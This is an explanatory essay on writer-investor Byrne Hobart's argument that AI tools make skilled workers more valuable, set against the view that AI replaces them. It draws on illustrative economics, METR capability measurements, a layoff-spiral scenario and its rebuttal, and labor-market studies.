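# Byrne Hobart on AI, productivity, labor markets and economic growth

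## Who Byrne Hobart is and what is in dispute

Byrne Hobart is a writer and investor who publishes The Diff, a newsletter on finance and technology. He and Tobias Huber wrote *Boom: Bubbles and the End of Stagnation*, which Stripe Press published on 19 November 2024. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that can write, summarize, answer questions and produce code. Hobart expects them to make many skilled workers more valuable, while the rival view is that AI will mainly replace those workers. A second dispute is whether AI can end technological stagnation, the claimed slowdown of progress outside computing since about 1970.

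Hobart worked in both technology and finance, the subjects of his newsletter, The Diff, before he started writing it. His biography there lists technology jobs at digital advertising agencies, Yahoo and 21.co, and finance jobs at the hedge fund SAC Capital (later Point72) and at 7Park Data and M Science, which sell research data to investors. He covers the two industries together because he regards both as laboratories. Software cycles are short and asset prices react to news almost at once, so an observer can see changes there that might take decades to appear in a slower business. Watching these industries is a sensible way to spot a change early, but a less reliable way to judge how far it will spread, since most people work in neither.

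The newsletter's readers come from the fields it covers. They include hedge fund managers, founders, venture capitalists and, by Hobart's count, 1.5 percent of the Forbes 400. He puts the total at more than 50,000 subscribers. His reputation among them owes a good deal to February 2023, when, as Arena Magazine's *Bubbling Up* recounts, he described Silicon Valley Bank as "technically insolvent" shortly before depositors ran on it. His aims for the newsletter go beyond picking stocks. In *Writing the first draft of financial history with Byrne Hobart*, an interview with the software and finance writer Patrick McKenzie, he said he wants to understand how people coordinate and what they want, and hopes to become a favorite primary source for historians of the 2020s.

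Huber is an angel investor with a doctorate from ETH Zurich, where he wrote a thesis on speculation in emerging technologies. He and Hobart use "bubble" to mean a period of shared optimism that draws in investment, a broader sense than the usual one of prices far above what an asset will earn. They argue that such periods can restart progress by making people willing to take risks. AI is a small part of the book. Hobart told City Journal in November 2024 that he and Huber had tried not to spend much time on it because they saw many other potential bubbles, including in healthcare and space.

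### What he publishes and what he owns

Hobart's views on AI reach the public through free essays, paid essays, a podcast and interviews. Free subscribers to The Diff get one full issue a week plus a weekend post of links. Paying subscribers get three more full issues a week and the archive, so about three quarters of the regular output is behind the paywall. Free readers of a typical premium post, such as *Why Do Venture Funds Target a Particular Ownership Level?* (Hobart, 2025), see a title, a date and subheadings such as "Data" and "Models", which are not enough to reconstruct the argument. Some of the paywalled material is directly relevant to work. In September 2025, for example, Hobart told free readers that they had missed an essay on OpenAI's report about how people use ChatGPT. The free essays therefore support claims about what Hobart has argued, but they are poor evidence that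 he has never considered a particular objection.

The Riff is a podcast in which Hobart talks with Erik Torenberg, who founded the podcast network Turpentine. It began in November 2023 and has 71 episodes in its catalogue, the last dated 24 April 2025. The notes to an April 2025 episode include the idea that AI might replace senior roles before junior ones. That would complicate the view of Hobart as an optimist about experienced workers, but the notes do not attribute the idea to either speaker. Interviews with full transcripts are safer evidence of his views than episode notes, though he talks more loosely than he writes.

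Hobart discloses his financial interests in companies in the same issues that discuss them. In *Working with a Copilot*, a free 2023 essay in The Diff, he recommended a code-completion tool called Mutable and said he was an investor in the company. A news item on AI search in the same issue disclosed that he was long Microsoft, meaning he would gain if its share price rose. In September 2025, The Diff's *A Sense of History* disclosed positions in Nvidia, Alphabet and Meta.

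How much should this worry a reader? Less than it might seem, on the particular question of complement or replacement. A company that sells coding assistants can profit from making programmers more productive, and it can also profit from helping an employer do without them. The shareholdings give Hobart a reason to think AI important. They give him little reason to prefer one account of its effect on workers. The newsletter's recruiting business is a different matter, since it depends on companies wanting to hire skilled people, and the audience consists largely of professionals who would like to hear that their expertise is about to appreciate. (The sponsor of that September 2025 issue, oddly enough, was Intercom, which advertised an AI customer-service agent with the promise of better support "without scaling their headcount.")

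Hobart's current role as a fund investor is less clear. Before the book came out, Inflection Fund named Hobart and Huber as its team and planned five very early-stage investments a year. Patrick Blumenthal runs the early-stage technology fund Anomaly, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Patrick Blumenthal*. In April 2025, he discussed the two men joining his next fund in an interview with one of his investors (Martin (2025), in *Interview with Patrick Blumenthal, Founder of Anomaly Fund*). *Are We Under-Bubbled?*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, calls them partners at Anomaly. Hobart's own biography at The Diff mentions neither fund. Blumenthal's statement is good evidence of an arrangement in 2025, but it does not establish that Hobart holds the role in December 2026.

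### The economic terms

When a *complement* to a worker's contribution becomes cheaper or better, that contribution becomes more valuable. Cheap video calls are a complement for a tax adviser with clients in several cities, because each hour of advice can reach more people willing to pay for it. When a *substitute* becomes cheaper or better, as dictation software is for a typist, demand for the worker's contribution falls.

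Someone has a *comparative advantage* in a task if they give up less other work to do it than another person would, even if the other person does every task better. Suppose that in an hour a senior accountant can reconcile six accounts or write three memos, while a junior can reconcile four accounts or write one memo. The senior is faster at both. But the senior gives up half a memo for each account, while the junior gives up only a quarter of one, so the office gets more done if the junior reconciles accounts. Hobart told McKenzie that he does something similar in his own trade, sometimes leaving a big story with a legal angle to the finance columnist Matt Levine, a trained lawyer, and writing about something else.

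The same arithmetic applies if the faster party is a machine, which is why economists often doubt that people will run out of useful things to do. But it doesn't show how much the remaining work will pay. The junior accountant keeps a comparative advantage in reconciling accounts even if the pay for it no longer covers rent.

*Price elasticity of demand* measures how strongly the quantity bought responds to a change in price:

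elasticity = percentage change in quantity ÷ percentage change in price

The result is normally negative, but economists usually drop the minus sign. For example, a translation office sells 1,000 pages a month at $50 a page, then cuts the price by 10 percent, to $45. If orders rise by 20 percent, the elasticity is 2 and revenue grows from $50,000 to $54,000. If orders rise by only 5 percent, the elasticity is 0.5 and revenue shrinks to $47,250. The outcome depends on how customers respond to the lower price and has little to do with the quality of the translators.

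*Labor productivity* is output per hour worked. If an insurance office's clerks settle 40 claims in 80 hours, their productivity is half a claim an hour. If a better form lets them settle 50 in the same time, productivity rises by a quarter. The measure can mislead because it can also rise when nobody works any faster, such as when the office fires its slowest clerk. Hobart pointed out to City Journal that productivity often jumps in the first year of a recession, because employers first dismiss the people who produce least. Economists also use "productivity" in a narrower sense, to mean the growth in output that additional hours and equipment don't account for, and Hobart switches between the two senses in the interview. Buying every clerk a second screen, for example, may raise output per hour without raising productivity in the narrower sense.

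Whether AI complements workers or substitutes for them can vary even within one office. Suppose a law firm reviews 100 contracts a year. Each contract takes a junior lawyer six hours to read and a partner four hours to advise on, for a total of 1,000 hours a year. The firm then buys an LLM tool that extracts and flags the clauses, so the junior needs only half an hour per contract to check the output. Each contract now takes four and a half hours, and labor productivity has more than doubled. The tool substitutes for most of the junior's reading. It complements the partner's work, because the same four hours of advice now yield a finished contract with less than half the total labor.

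What happens to employment depends on the clients. Suppose the firm bills by the hour and passes the saving on.

| Contracts a year | Junior's hours | Partner's hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, before the tool | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 100, with the tool | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| 150, with the tool | 75 | 600 | 675 |
| 250, with the tool | 125 | 1,000 | 1,125 |

If cheaper reviews bring in 250 contracts, the firm needs more hours of legal work than before, and the partner's own hours grow by 150 percent. The junior still loses about four fifths of the old work. With only 150 contracts, total hours fall by a third. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The tool, the task and the productivity gain are the same in the last three rows, yet a person could truthfully call the outcome augmentation or replacement, depending on the row and the column. The example also assumes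 that neither the junior nor the tool can take over any of the advising, and much of the real disagreement is about those assumptions. David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, opens a list of big questions in his 2026 lecture slides by asking for which *activities* AI is a substitute or a complement (Autor (2026), in *LAIbor Economics*). He then asks whether thinking in tasks is enough or whether economists need a richer notion of a job.

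### The two positions

On the first view, AI raises the value of skilled people. Hobart compares an LLM to a tireless but error-prone subordinate, so the person using it gets something like a promotion to manager. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) summarizes a paper by academic economists, who argue that the right tools make expertise more valuable by extending what experts can do and where they can do it. Their examples include teachers, patent examiners and electricians' assistants. As in the partner's column of the table, judgment was always scarce, and it becomes worth more once the routine work around it is cheap. The economists worry that business habits and incentives will still push firms toward tools that replace people, and they want governments to counter that pressure. Their case therefore describes what AI could do for workers if firms choose well,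 and isn't a forecast.

On the second view, AI replaces them. Truth on the Market's *Why Humans Are (Probably) Not Headed for the Glue Factory* presents this argument, before disputing it, through an analogy with horses, which became obsolete because tractors could do their work. It quotes Elon Musk's prediction that AI will "replace all jobs" and the description of AI as "a general labor substitute" by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The analogy depends on the word "general". Earlier office software took over particular tasks and left people the rest. But advising, checking and managing are tasks too, and the definition of a complement doesn't reserve them for humans. If a later model can do the partner's four hours of work, the same thing happens to the partner's column as to the junior's. Comparative advantage offers little reassurance because it promises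 a person some role but no particular wage, just as horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived but no longer earned enough to cover their feed.

People who accept that AI will displace some workers may still disagree about timing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), in a survey of the debate, distinguishes "the alarmed", who expect AI to take over a large portion of white-collar work within about a decade, from "the patient", who expect AI to displace and complement workers at the same time, over several decades or longer. Workers' chances of adjusting are very different in the two cases.

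The positions differ on two questions. One is which workers gain. The law firm could report higher output and total pay even as its junior positions disappeared, and national averages can hide such losses in the same way. For example, in a 2026 brief, SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reported no general collapse in US jobs but some evidence that AI may be reducing demand for young white-collar workers. The dividing line could fall between juniors and seniors, between people with and without rare knowledge, or somewhere else, and where it falls matters more to most readers of The Diff than the average effect does.

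The other question is whether the gains reach the whole economy. Suppose legal review accounts for one percent of an economy's spending and AI halves its cost. That is a one-time saving of half a percent. To end a stagnation that has lasted half a century, AI would have to do the same across a great many activities, keep cutting costs, or speed up the discovery of new technologies. This question is independent of the first. If AI replaced most office workers, output per hour could rise sharply while their wages fell. AI could also make every analyst and programmer better off and still leave construction, medicine and energy about as productive as they are now.

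## Why Hobart expects AI to make skilled workers more valuable

Hobart made his case in "Working with a Copilot", an essay of advice to white-collar workers. The Diff published it in April 2023, almost certainly on Monday the 17th, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. Hobart mentions that Marpai, a health-technology company, had priced a share offering that morning, and Marpai (2023) announced the price on 17 April. He also discusses a news story about Samsung and Google that, according to Fortune (2023), appeared on Sunday the 16th. Chatbots at the time could take in a long transcript only if the user pasted it in pieces.

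Hobart opens with a joke that compares an LLM to a subordinate. He tells readers that they have probably lost their jobs but have been promoted, on probation, to manage an assistant who costs $20 a month, knows a little about almost everything and makes elementary mistakes that call for close supervision.

Hobart reasons that most white-collar work consists of taking in information, analyzing it and passing on the result, so software can do part of nearly any such job. But he expects workers to be promoted rather than simply fired, because anyone still drawing a salary is probably doing something that a script can't do "just yet". That inference is fair for past software but a weak guide to what the next model can do, and the words "just yet" suggest that Hobart knew this.

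He then asks the new manager which of their tasks a machine can do, and which of those are the most important complements to the rest of their work. Automating a task like turning notes into bullet points saves some time but changes nothing else. Other tasks limit the work around them, and once a machine can do them, the best response may be to do far more of them.

### What gains value when reading and drafting get cheap

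Hobart's main example of such a task is taking in a lot of information and picking out the important parts. This complements domain expertise, because somebody has to know which parts are important and what to do about them. When the reading takes less time, an expert can get more done in an hour.

Hobart argues that when a coding assistant can supply a forgotten command, the value of memory shifts to knowing what you would never think to look up. ChatGPT would readily fit a straight line to data that follow a curve, or run an analysis on ten data points when ten thousand would be too few. A user who doesn't recognize the error has no reason to ask about it.

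In a 2024 conversation with McKenzie, *Bits, Bytes, and Burgers with Byrne Hobart*, he gave an example from his own work. He had asked ChatGPT about the early history of share buybacks, in which a company buys its own stock. The first answer was that they didn't really happen before the 1950s. When he pressed further, he got examples that turned out not to match real events. Hobart then searched Google for buybacks and various dates in the 1920s and 1930s, came across a table of oil-company valuations from around 1932, and bought the book he thought it must have come from. The book described many buybacks. He knew enough market history to distrust the first answer, and enough about books to guess that an author who compiles one such table has compiled others. A model that can search archives by itself would take over some of that work, though it would still need a reason to keep searching.

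Hobart similarly argues that good decisions are worth more now that bad ones have become quick and cheap to carry out. This is plausible if one decision now governs a week's output instead of a morning's. But it also requires employers to tell good decisions from bad ones, and Hobart himself expects a boom in overconfidence because LLMs sound better informed than they are. Clients who can't tell whether a fluent analysis is sound have little reason to pay extra for one that is.

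Hobart calls his argument about context the core of his thesis. An LLM can consider only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. People can hold only about seven unrelated items in short-term memory, but they group related ideas, reason by analogy and recall a detail long after it last mattered. A manager uses this broader view to coordinate people who each see part of the work, and Hobart thinks the user of an LLM does the same.

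### The analyst and the programmer

An equity analyst studies a group of companies and judges what their shares are worth. The analyst reads those companies' announcements and the transcripts of their calls with investors. Ideally the analyst would also read the same material from each company's biggest customers, suppliers and indirect competitors, but there isn't time. An analyst who covers ten companies, each with six of these related firms, would have sixty extra transcripts to read every quarter. In Hobart's example, the analyst has an LLM summarize them.

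The analyst needs expertise to decide what information would be valuable before asking the model to find it. A general summary of an Nvidia earnings call is less useful than one written for somebody who follows cloud companies, rival chip makers or PC gaming. Hobart adds that the people who gain most are those who are short of time and whose expertise has increasing returns, meaning that each new fact is worth more to someone who already knows many others to connect it with.

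Investing is an awkward example, though, because an analyst profits by knowing something other investors don't. An analyst at a rival fund can read the same sixty summaries for $20 a month, and share prices soon reflect what the suppliers said. The quality of their questions then separates the two analysts. This supports Hobart's claim that expertise matters more, but it doesn't mean that analysts as a group will earn more.

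In his own programming projects, Hobart would sketch out a program, write a descriptive name for each routine part and let the model fill it in. He also found interruptions less disruptive, because he could see where he had stopped from the last few questions in the chat. Coding assistants can find a library (a package of ready-made code) that the programmer didn't know about, adapt a task to that library's quirks, or, if no suitable library exists, write the code it would have contained. He writes that they are most useful when many people have done something similar but nobody has done exactly the same thing. He jokes that this describes more than 99 percent of knowledge workers' tasks. If he is right, that is at least as encouraging for employers who want fewer programmers as it is for skilled programmers.

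Hasty code creates future maintenance work, which programmers call "technical debt", and Hobart warns that AI lets them build up a year's worth in an afternoon. He therefore advises using languages that are easy to read, because programmers will spend more of their day checking code they didn't write. On one project, ChatGPT put the same routine into three different functions. It easily wrote a single shared one when Hobart asked, but he had to notice the problem first.

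He also recommends checking for errors against outside information. If a website reports 815 search results and a program for collecting them returns 815, the program probably works. Programmers should write such checks anyway but often skip them when they're busy. These checks make AI-written code safer to use, but they also reduce the need for a human supervisor, because a computer can compare two numbers as easily as a person can.

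### Ten times the output

Hobart remarks that the best response to a 90 percent cut in cost is sometimes to produce ten times as much. He offers no model of when that is true. The calculation below is an illustration and isn't his.

Suppose the human time needed for each unit of work falls to a tenth, and the price falls to a tenth as well. The percentage formula for elasticity suits small price changes, so treat the big cut as a long series of small ones with the same elasticity, *e*, at every step. Then:

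output multiplies by 10^e

human hours multiply by 10^e × 1/10 = 10^(e−1)

A hypothetical office writes 100 research reports a year, each taking ten hours and selling for $1,000. After the change, each report takes one hour and sells for $100.

| Elasticity | Output multiplies by | Reports a year | Human hours | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | – | 100 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 316 | 316 | $31,600 |
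| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| 1.5 | 31.6 | 3,162 | 3,162 | $316,200 |

Hours fall whenever *e* is below 1, because the exponent is then negative. Hobart's tenfold increase corresponds to an elasticity of exactly 1, so the office sells ten times as many reports and needs as much human work as before. With an elasticity of 0.5, output more than triples and hours fall by about two thirds.

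Revenue per human hour is $100 in every row, so customers receive the whole saving. For workers to earn more per hour, the price has to fall by less than the time does. If the time still falls to a tenth but the price falls only to a fifth, revenue per hour doubles to $200 (before paying for the AI). But output then grows only by a factor of 5^e, so human hours grow only if the elasticity is above about 1.43. Higher pay per hour therefore makes it harder to keep everybody employed. Hobart ends the essay by predicting that people who produce text or code will move up a level and "make a lot more". He could mean output or money, and in this model an office can easily get more of one without more of the other.

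Much skilled work, like the analyst's summaries, isn't priced by the unit, but a similar limit applies. The fund will want more summaries only as long as the next one is useful, and summarizing the sixtieth transcript probably adds less than summarizing the sixth.

Hobart predicts that companies will run experiments to measure the price elasticity of white-collar services. For instance, a business that offers live chat with human staff could price it at break-even and count the new customers, expecting the service to become profitable as improving models take over more of the chatting.

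### His other predictions

Hobart expects many employers to move from hourly pay, or salaries with few incentives, to piecework or an equivalent bonus. If AI lets one person hold four jobs, everyone is better off if that person does four times the work at one job for four times the money and avoids most of the meetings and paperwork. (Hobart puts the saving in administration at 80 percent, although going from four jobs to one would save 75 percent.) This works only as long as the rate per piece holds up, and employers have little reason to keep paying the old rate once every applicant can do the work of four. Piecework also rewards volume, which can encourage programmers to produce code that quickly adds technical debt.

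Hobart thinks salespeople may do unusually well. AI can most easily handle the first contacts with a customer, which leaves the salesperson more time for valuable conversations. The more automated a product is, the more its sale depends on trust in a particular person. He expects the range of outcomes for salespeople to widen, mostly upward. This is one of his stronger predictions because it depends only on buyers continuing to want a person to hold responsible, not on AI making mistakes.

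Hobart's forecast for private equity, in which investors buy whole companies and reorganize them, is much less promising for employees. He predicts that investors will make fortunes by finding companies with unique data and labor-intensive ways of using it, then running the same process with far fewer people. AI substitutes for the staff in this case, while the data's owner gains because the data becomes relatively more valuable as AI models become interchangeable.

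AI might let poorer countries skip a stage of development, as cell phones did for many. Hobart imagines such a country building 80 percent of a McKinsey or a Goldman Sachs at a fraction of the cost. But he says rich countries will set the market price of using the models, because AI there is "a substitute for much more expensive labor." If a consultant in New York costs twenty times as much as one in Dhaka, a price that seems trivial to an employer in New York may not seem trivial to one in Dhaka. The price could still fall far enough, as it did for cell phones, which were a luxury in the 1980s. Although his essay is about complements, Hobart starts from the wages AI would save when he considers what an employer would pay for it.

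### Does the subordinate still need a manager?

In 2023, close supervision was a fair description of what an LLM needed. The best measure of how far this has changed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers time professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, run each model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

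probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the model's running time, which is usually much shorter.

In his essay, Hobart had called the human ability to remember context "GPT-5-worthy". When GPT-5 arrived in 2025, METR estimated its time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, about seven times as long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's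 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. METR's original plot had shown the horizon doubling every four months, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to thirty minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early progress less impressive, but current models are well past this range. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time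 changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 16-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 7 to 37 hours. Even 7 hours is most of a working day, whereas the subordinate Hobart described needed supervision from one function to the next.

Half of the longest tasks still fail, but the failures aren't spread evenly. On tasks of about GPT-5's own horizon, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who knew which tasks were in the first group could leave them unchecked. Where answers can be tested automatically, a computer can reject the failures and try again. So for well-specified software work, elementary mistakes are a much weaker reason to have a manager than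 they were in 2023.

Hobart's premise holds up better where nobody can write such a test. Newsroom America describes two exercises in the November study that called for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are close to what Hobart expects the human manager to contribute.

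Evidence from actual workplaces supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from that research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam criticizes the extrapolations more than the measurements, but a gap that large suggests that ordinary work includes much that benchmark tasks leave out.

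Human time also still matters when people and models work together. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People using the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The better model complemented human effort by making each hour about 1.8 times as productive. It also cut the human time needed for the same result by about 45 percent, so the effect on jobs again depends on how much demand for faster scripts grows.

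### If the manager becomes unnecessary

Hobart doesn't treat AI's current limits as permanent. He told McKenzie that he had joked in about 2020 about keeping a close eye on GPT-4, and that AI hadn't replaced him yet but kept getting closer. It may eventually reach the point where an agent can carry out a whole project and check the result at least as well as its supervisor.

The argument from error then fails completely, because people don't need to catch mistakes that the agent catches itself. The argument from demand also fails, at least as a reason to expect jobs. If the human time per report falls to a thousandth while the price falls only to a tenth, because computing still costs money, human hours are multiplied by 10^e ÷ 1,000. The elasticity e would have to reach 3 to keep hours level. If the human time per report falls to zero, total human hours also fall to zero regardless of demand,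 though output could still grow enormously.

Knowledge of context is a longer-lasting advantage. METR compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project, and an experienced employee knows things that appear in no instructions, such as why the last system failed or which client says yes but means no. An agent can't use that knowledge until somebody supplies it, but people can write a lot of it down. Hobart expects the newest and the most experienced workers to do best, partly because experienced workers have more tacit knowledge to codify. They can sell that knowledge while it is scarce, but once it is in the company's files, the company can use it without them.

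The advantages that survive best are those that don't depend on the person being better at the task. A customer may want a particular human to answer for a decision, which protects some salespeople and advisers. A company may own data that no model has had access to, which protects its shareholders, who may or may not also be workers. Elsewhere in the same issue, commenting on proposed European rules for AI, Hobart wrote that it is almost always better to maximize the benefits of a new technology first and deal with the economic harm through redistribution afterwards. If AI needed no manager, much more would depend on that redistribution.

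## Which workers gain and which are replaced

In his April 2023 essay in The Diff, Hobart predicted that AI would most help early-career and very experienced workers. Early-career workers haven't settled into a preferred way of working, and their short track records mean employers have to judge them by what they produce now. Very experienced workers have more tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and seldom write down. They also know more people who could become customers or partners. Hobart advised everyone else to work out which of the two groups they could more easily join.

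The forecast for beginners explains how a newly hired junior could do well with AI, but not why a firm would hire one if AI does the work that juniors used to do. Hobart took up that question in *"Do Firms Need Juniors?" Might be the Wrong Question* (The Diff, 31 March 2025). He pointed out that word processors, spreadsheets and compilers (which turn a programmer's code into instructions for the machine) each eliminated tasks that beginners had learned on, but junior jobs survived.

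Hobart also concluded that in some careers AI is partly a substitute for senior staff. An LLM still needs supervision, as a junior does, but it also connects ideas across fields and can list the mistakes a newcomer is likely to make, which is what firms keep experienced people for.

The notes to the next day's episode of The Riff, Hobart and Torenberg's *Chinese Free Trade, AI Managers, and Why AI Art is Art* (2025), add that AI provides "synthetic wisdom" without requiring equity, the share in the company that an experienced adviser to a start-up might want. Hobart makes much the same argument in his own words in the essay, so at least the general idea is his.

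Hobart's 2023 and 2025 forecasts are only partly consistent. In both, beginners gain if an LLM can give them advice they would otherwise wait years for, and experienced workers keep their contacts and any knowledge that is hard to put into text (his examples are therapy and operating heavy equipment). But in 2023 he argued that cheap reading and drafting would make expertise more valuable, and by 2025 he thought that knowledge and judgment were becoming commodities. He reconciles the two by arguing that, for now, people gain more by using LLMs to make themselves smarter than by using them as a replacement for brains. Later, when intelligence is plentiful, "firm handshakes and funny icebreakers" will count for more in jobs that don't push anyone to their intellectual limits. Hobart infers that AI may end up favoring the old over the young. That follows for contacts and reputation, but not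 for height and good looks, which he also mentions.

Hobart also weakened the claim about replacement by writing that the realistic alternative to an LLM's output is often nothing. A founder who uses an LLM for advice but could never have afforded an experienced adviser hasn't replaced one. The threat to senior staff should be greatest where the work is well documented in public and open to almost anyone, such as starting a company online or trading from a brokerage account.

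*Tweaking the Software Engineer Labor Market*, *Who Decides What AI Can Do?* and *LLMs and the Techno-Traditionalist Turn*, all published in The Diff in 2026, may also be relevant, but free readers can see only their headings.

### The layoff spiral

On the rival view, career stage hardly matters because AI will replace people at every level, and the damage will then spread to everybody else. The most vivid version is *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), published that February by CitriniResearch, a firm that writes for investors. The idea came from Alap Shah, chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management. The piece is written as a memo from June 2028 and is labeled a scenario, not a prediction. It fueled a selloff, according to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026).

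In the scenario, AI improves and companies lay off white-collar staff. The laid-off workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue. To protect their margins, those companies buy more AI and lay off more staff. Ordinary recessions correct themselves because builders who have built too much stop building, interest rates fall and construction resumes. In the scenario, however, the savings from each round of layoffs pay for the AI that makes the next round possible. Laid-off office workers also compete for other jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and an influx of such drivers lowers everyone's pay.

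The job losses reduce spending sharply because they fall on people who spend a lot. CitriniResearch says the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, and assumes that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. Shah told Bloomberg that 5 percent of white-collar workers could lose their jobs, which at the same ratio would cut discretionary spending by 7.5 to 10 percent. By June 2028 in the scenario, unemployment is 10.2 percent, the S&P 500 is 38 percent below its peak, and labor's share of GDP has fallen from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent.

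A small calculation, which is an illustration and not CitriniResearch's, helps to show what the spiral needs. Let *W* be the first round of wage cuts, *b* the spending lost for each dollar of lost wages, and *k* the further wages that firms cut for each dollar of lost sales. Then:

total wages lost = W × (1 + bk + (bk)² + …) = W ÷ (1 − bk), if bk is below 1

If *b* is 0.8 and *k* is 0.5, an initial cut of $100 million grows to about $167 million and stops there. The losses can grow without limit only if *bk* reaches 1 or better AI keeps causing new initial cuts. CitriniResearch relies mainly on the second condition, so its claim that the spiral has "no natural brake" depends mostly on how fast AI improves and how fast firms adopt it.

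Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied two days later with *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026). Flight cited data available that February showing that unemployment was 4.28 percent, job postings for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year, and the share of people using AI for work every day was roughly stable. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and Flight saw no sign of the sudden jump in daily use that imminent displacement of workers would require.

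His second argument is that automating much more office work would raise demand for computing power and therefore its price, and companies would stop replacing people once the machine cost more than the person. In a follow-up, *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), Flight added that the computing a task needs grows with the square of its complexity. This limit is real but may be far off. In the scenario, an AI agent does the product manager's job for $200 a month, while she had earned $15,000. The price would have to rise 75-fold before she was the cheaper option.

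The third argument is that the money workers lose goes to others, who will spend or invest some of it. Citadel Securities objects that output can't boom while demand for it collapses, because total output equals total spending by consumers, investors, governments and foreign buyers. In CitriniResearch's example, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million. Workers lose $30 million, of which $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. If the recipients spend 30 cents of every dollar that workers lose, the net value of *b* in the calculation above falls to 0.5, and the total loss falls from $167 million to $133 million.

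This is a good answer to what CitriniResearch calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. But it doesn't rule out a recession, in which output and spending fall together, and the scenario includes one by mid-2027. Flight's reply is also much stronger against the spiral than against the replacement of workers, since he accepts that if firms can replace nearly all labor at a stable cost, labor's share of income could collapse even as total demand holds up.

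### Jobs that AI affects evenly or unevenly

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied what happened to occupations as US employers adopted AI between 2010 and 2023. They used résumés to find out which firms had staff building AI applications and what the applications did, then compared those applications with the tasks in each occupation. From this they measured the average exposure of an occupation's tasks to AI and how unevenly that exposure was spread across those tasks.

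Suppose two jobs each have four equal tasks. In the first job, AI can do half of every task. In the second, it can do all of two tasks and none of the other two. Both jobs have the same average exposure to AI, but the second worker can move all their time to the two tasks AI can't do. Hampole and colleagues found that when an occupation's average exposure rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in the data), its share of its firm's employment fell by about 14 percent. When the unevenness of exposure across tasks rose by one standard deviation, with the average held constant, the share rose by 8 percent.

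Growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, which would distort a simple comparison. To address this, the researchers predicted each firm's adoption from the growth of AI staff at the companies it usually recruited from. The method works if those companies' AI hiring is unrelated to other changes affecting the firm, but a boom in a shared industry could violate that condition.

The result supports both sides. Hobart's advice to automate some tasks and do more of the work around them depends on exposure to AI being uneven across a worker's tasks. When exposure is even, AI replaces workers, as the rival view predicts. Overall employment effects were small, partly because firms that used AI grew. But the data mostly predate generative AI, and a model that gets better at everything would favor the rival view, because it raises average exposure and leaves workers fewer tasks to move to.

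### Freelancers

Companies can stop buying freelance work without firing anybody, so replacement by AI should show up early in freelance spending. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) examined payments by thousands of businesses that use Ramp, the expense-management company where Stevens works. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent. The share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the businesses that had used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

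Stevens compared firms by how much they had relied on freelancers before ChatGPT. For each dollar they cut from spending on freelance marketplaces, the most reliant firms spent only 3 cents more on AI, while the next most reliant group spent 30 cents more.

This is evidence for the rival view, at least for small, well-defined jobs that a company can describe in a posting. The size of the saving is much less certain. Stevens notes that the most reliant firms had been spending even more on freelancers in late 2021, so their spending may already have been falling. Firms picked for unusually heavy use in one quarter also tend to return toward normal levels, with or without AI. The 3 cents also excludes spending on any engineers a firm hired to make the AI useful and any freelancers it continued to pay directly.

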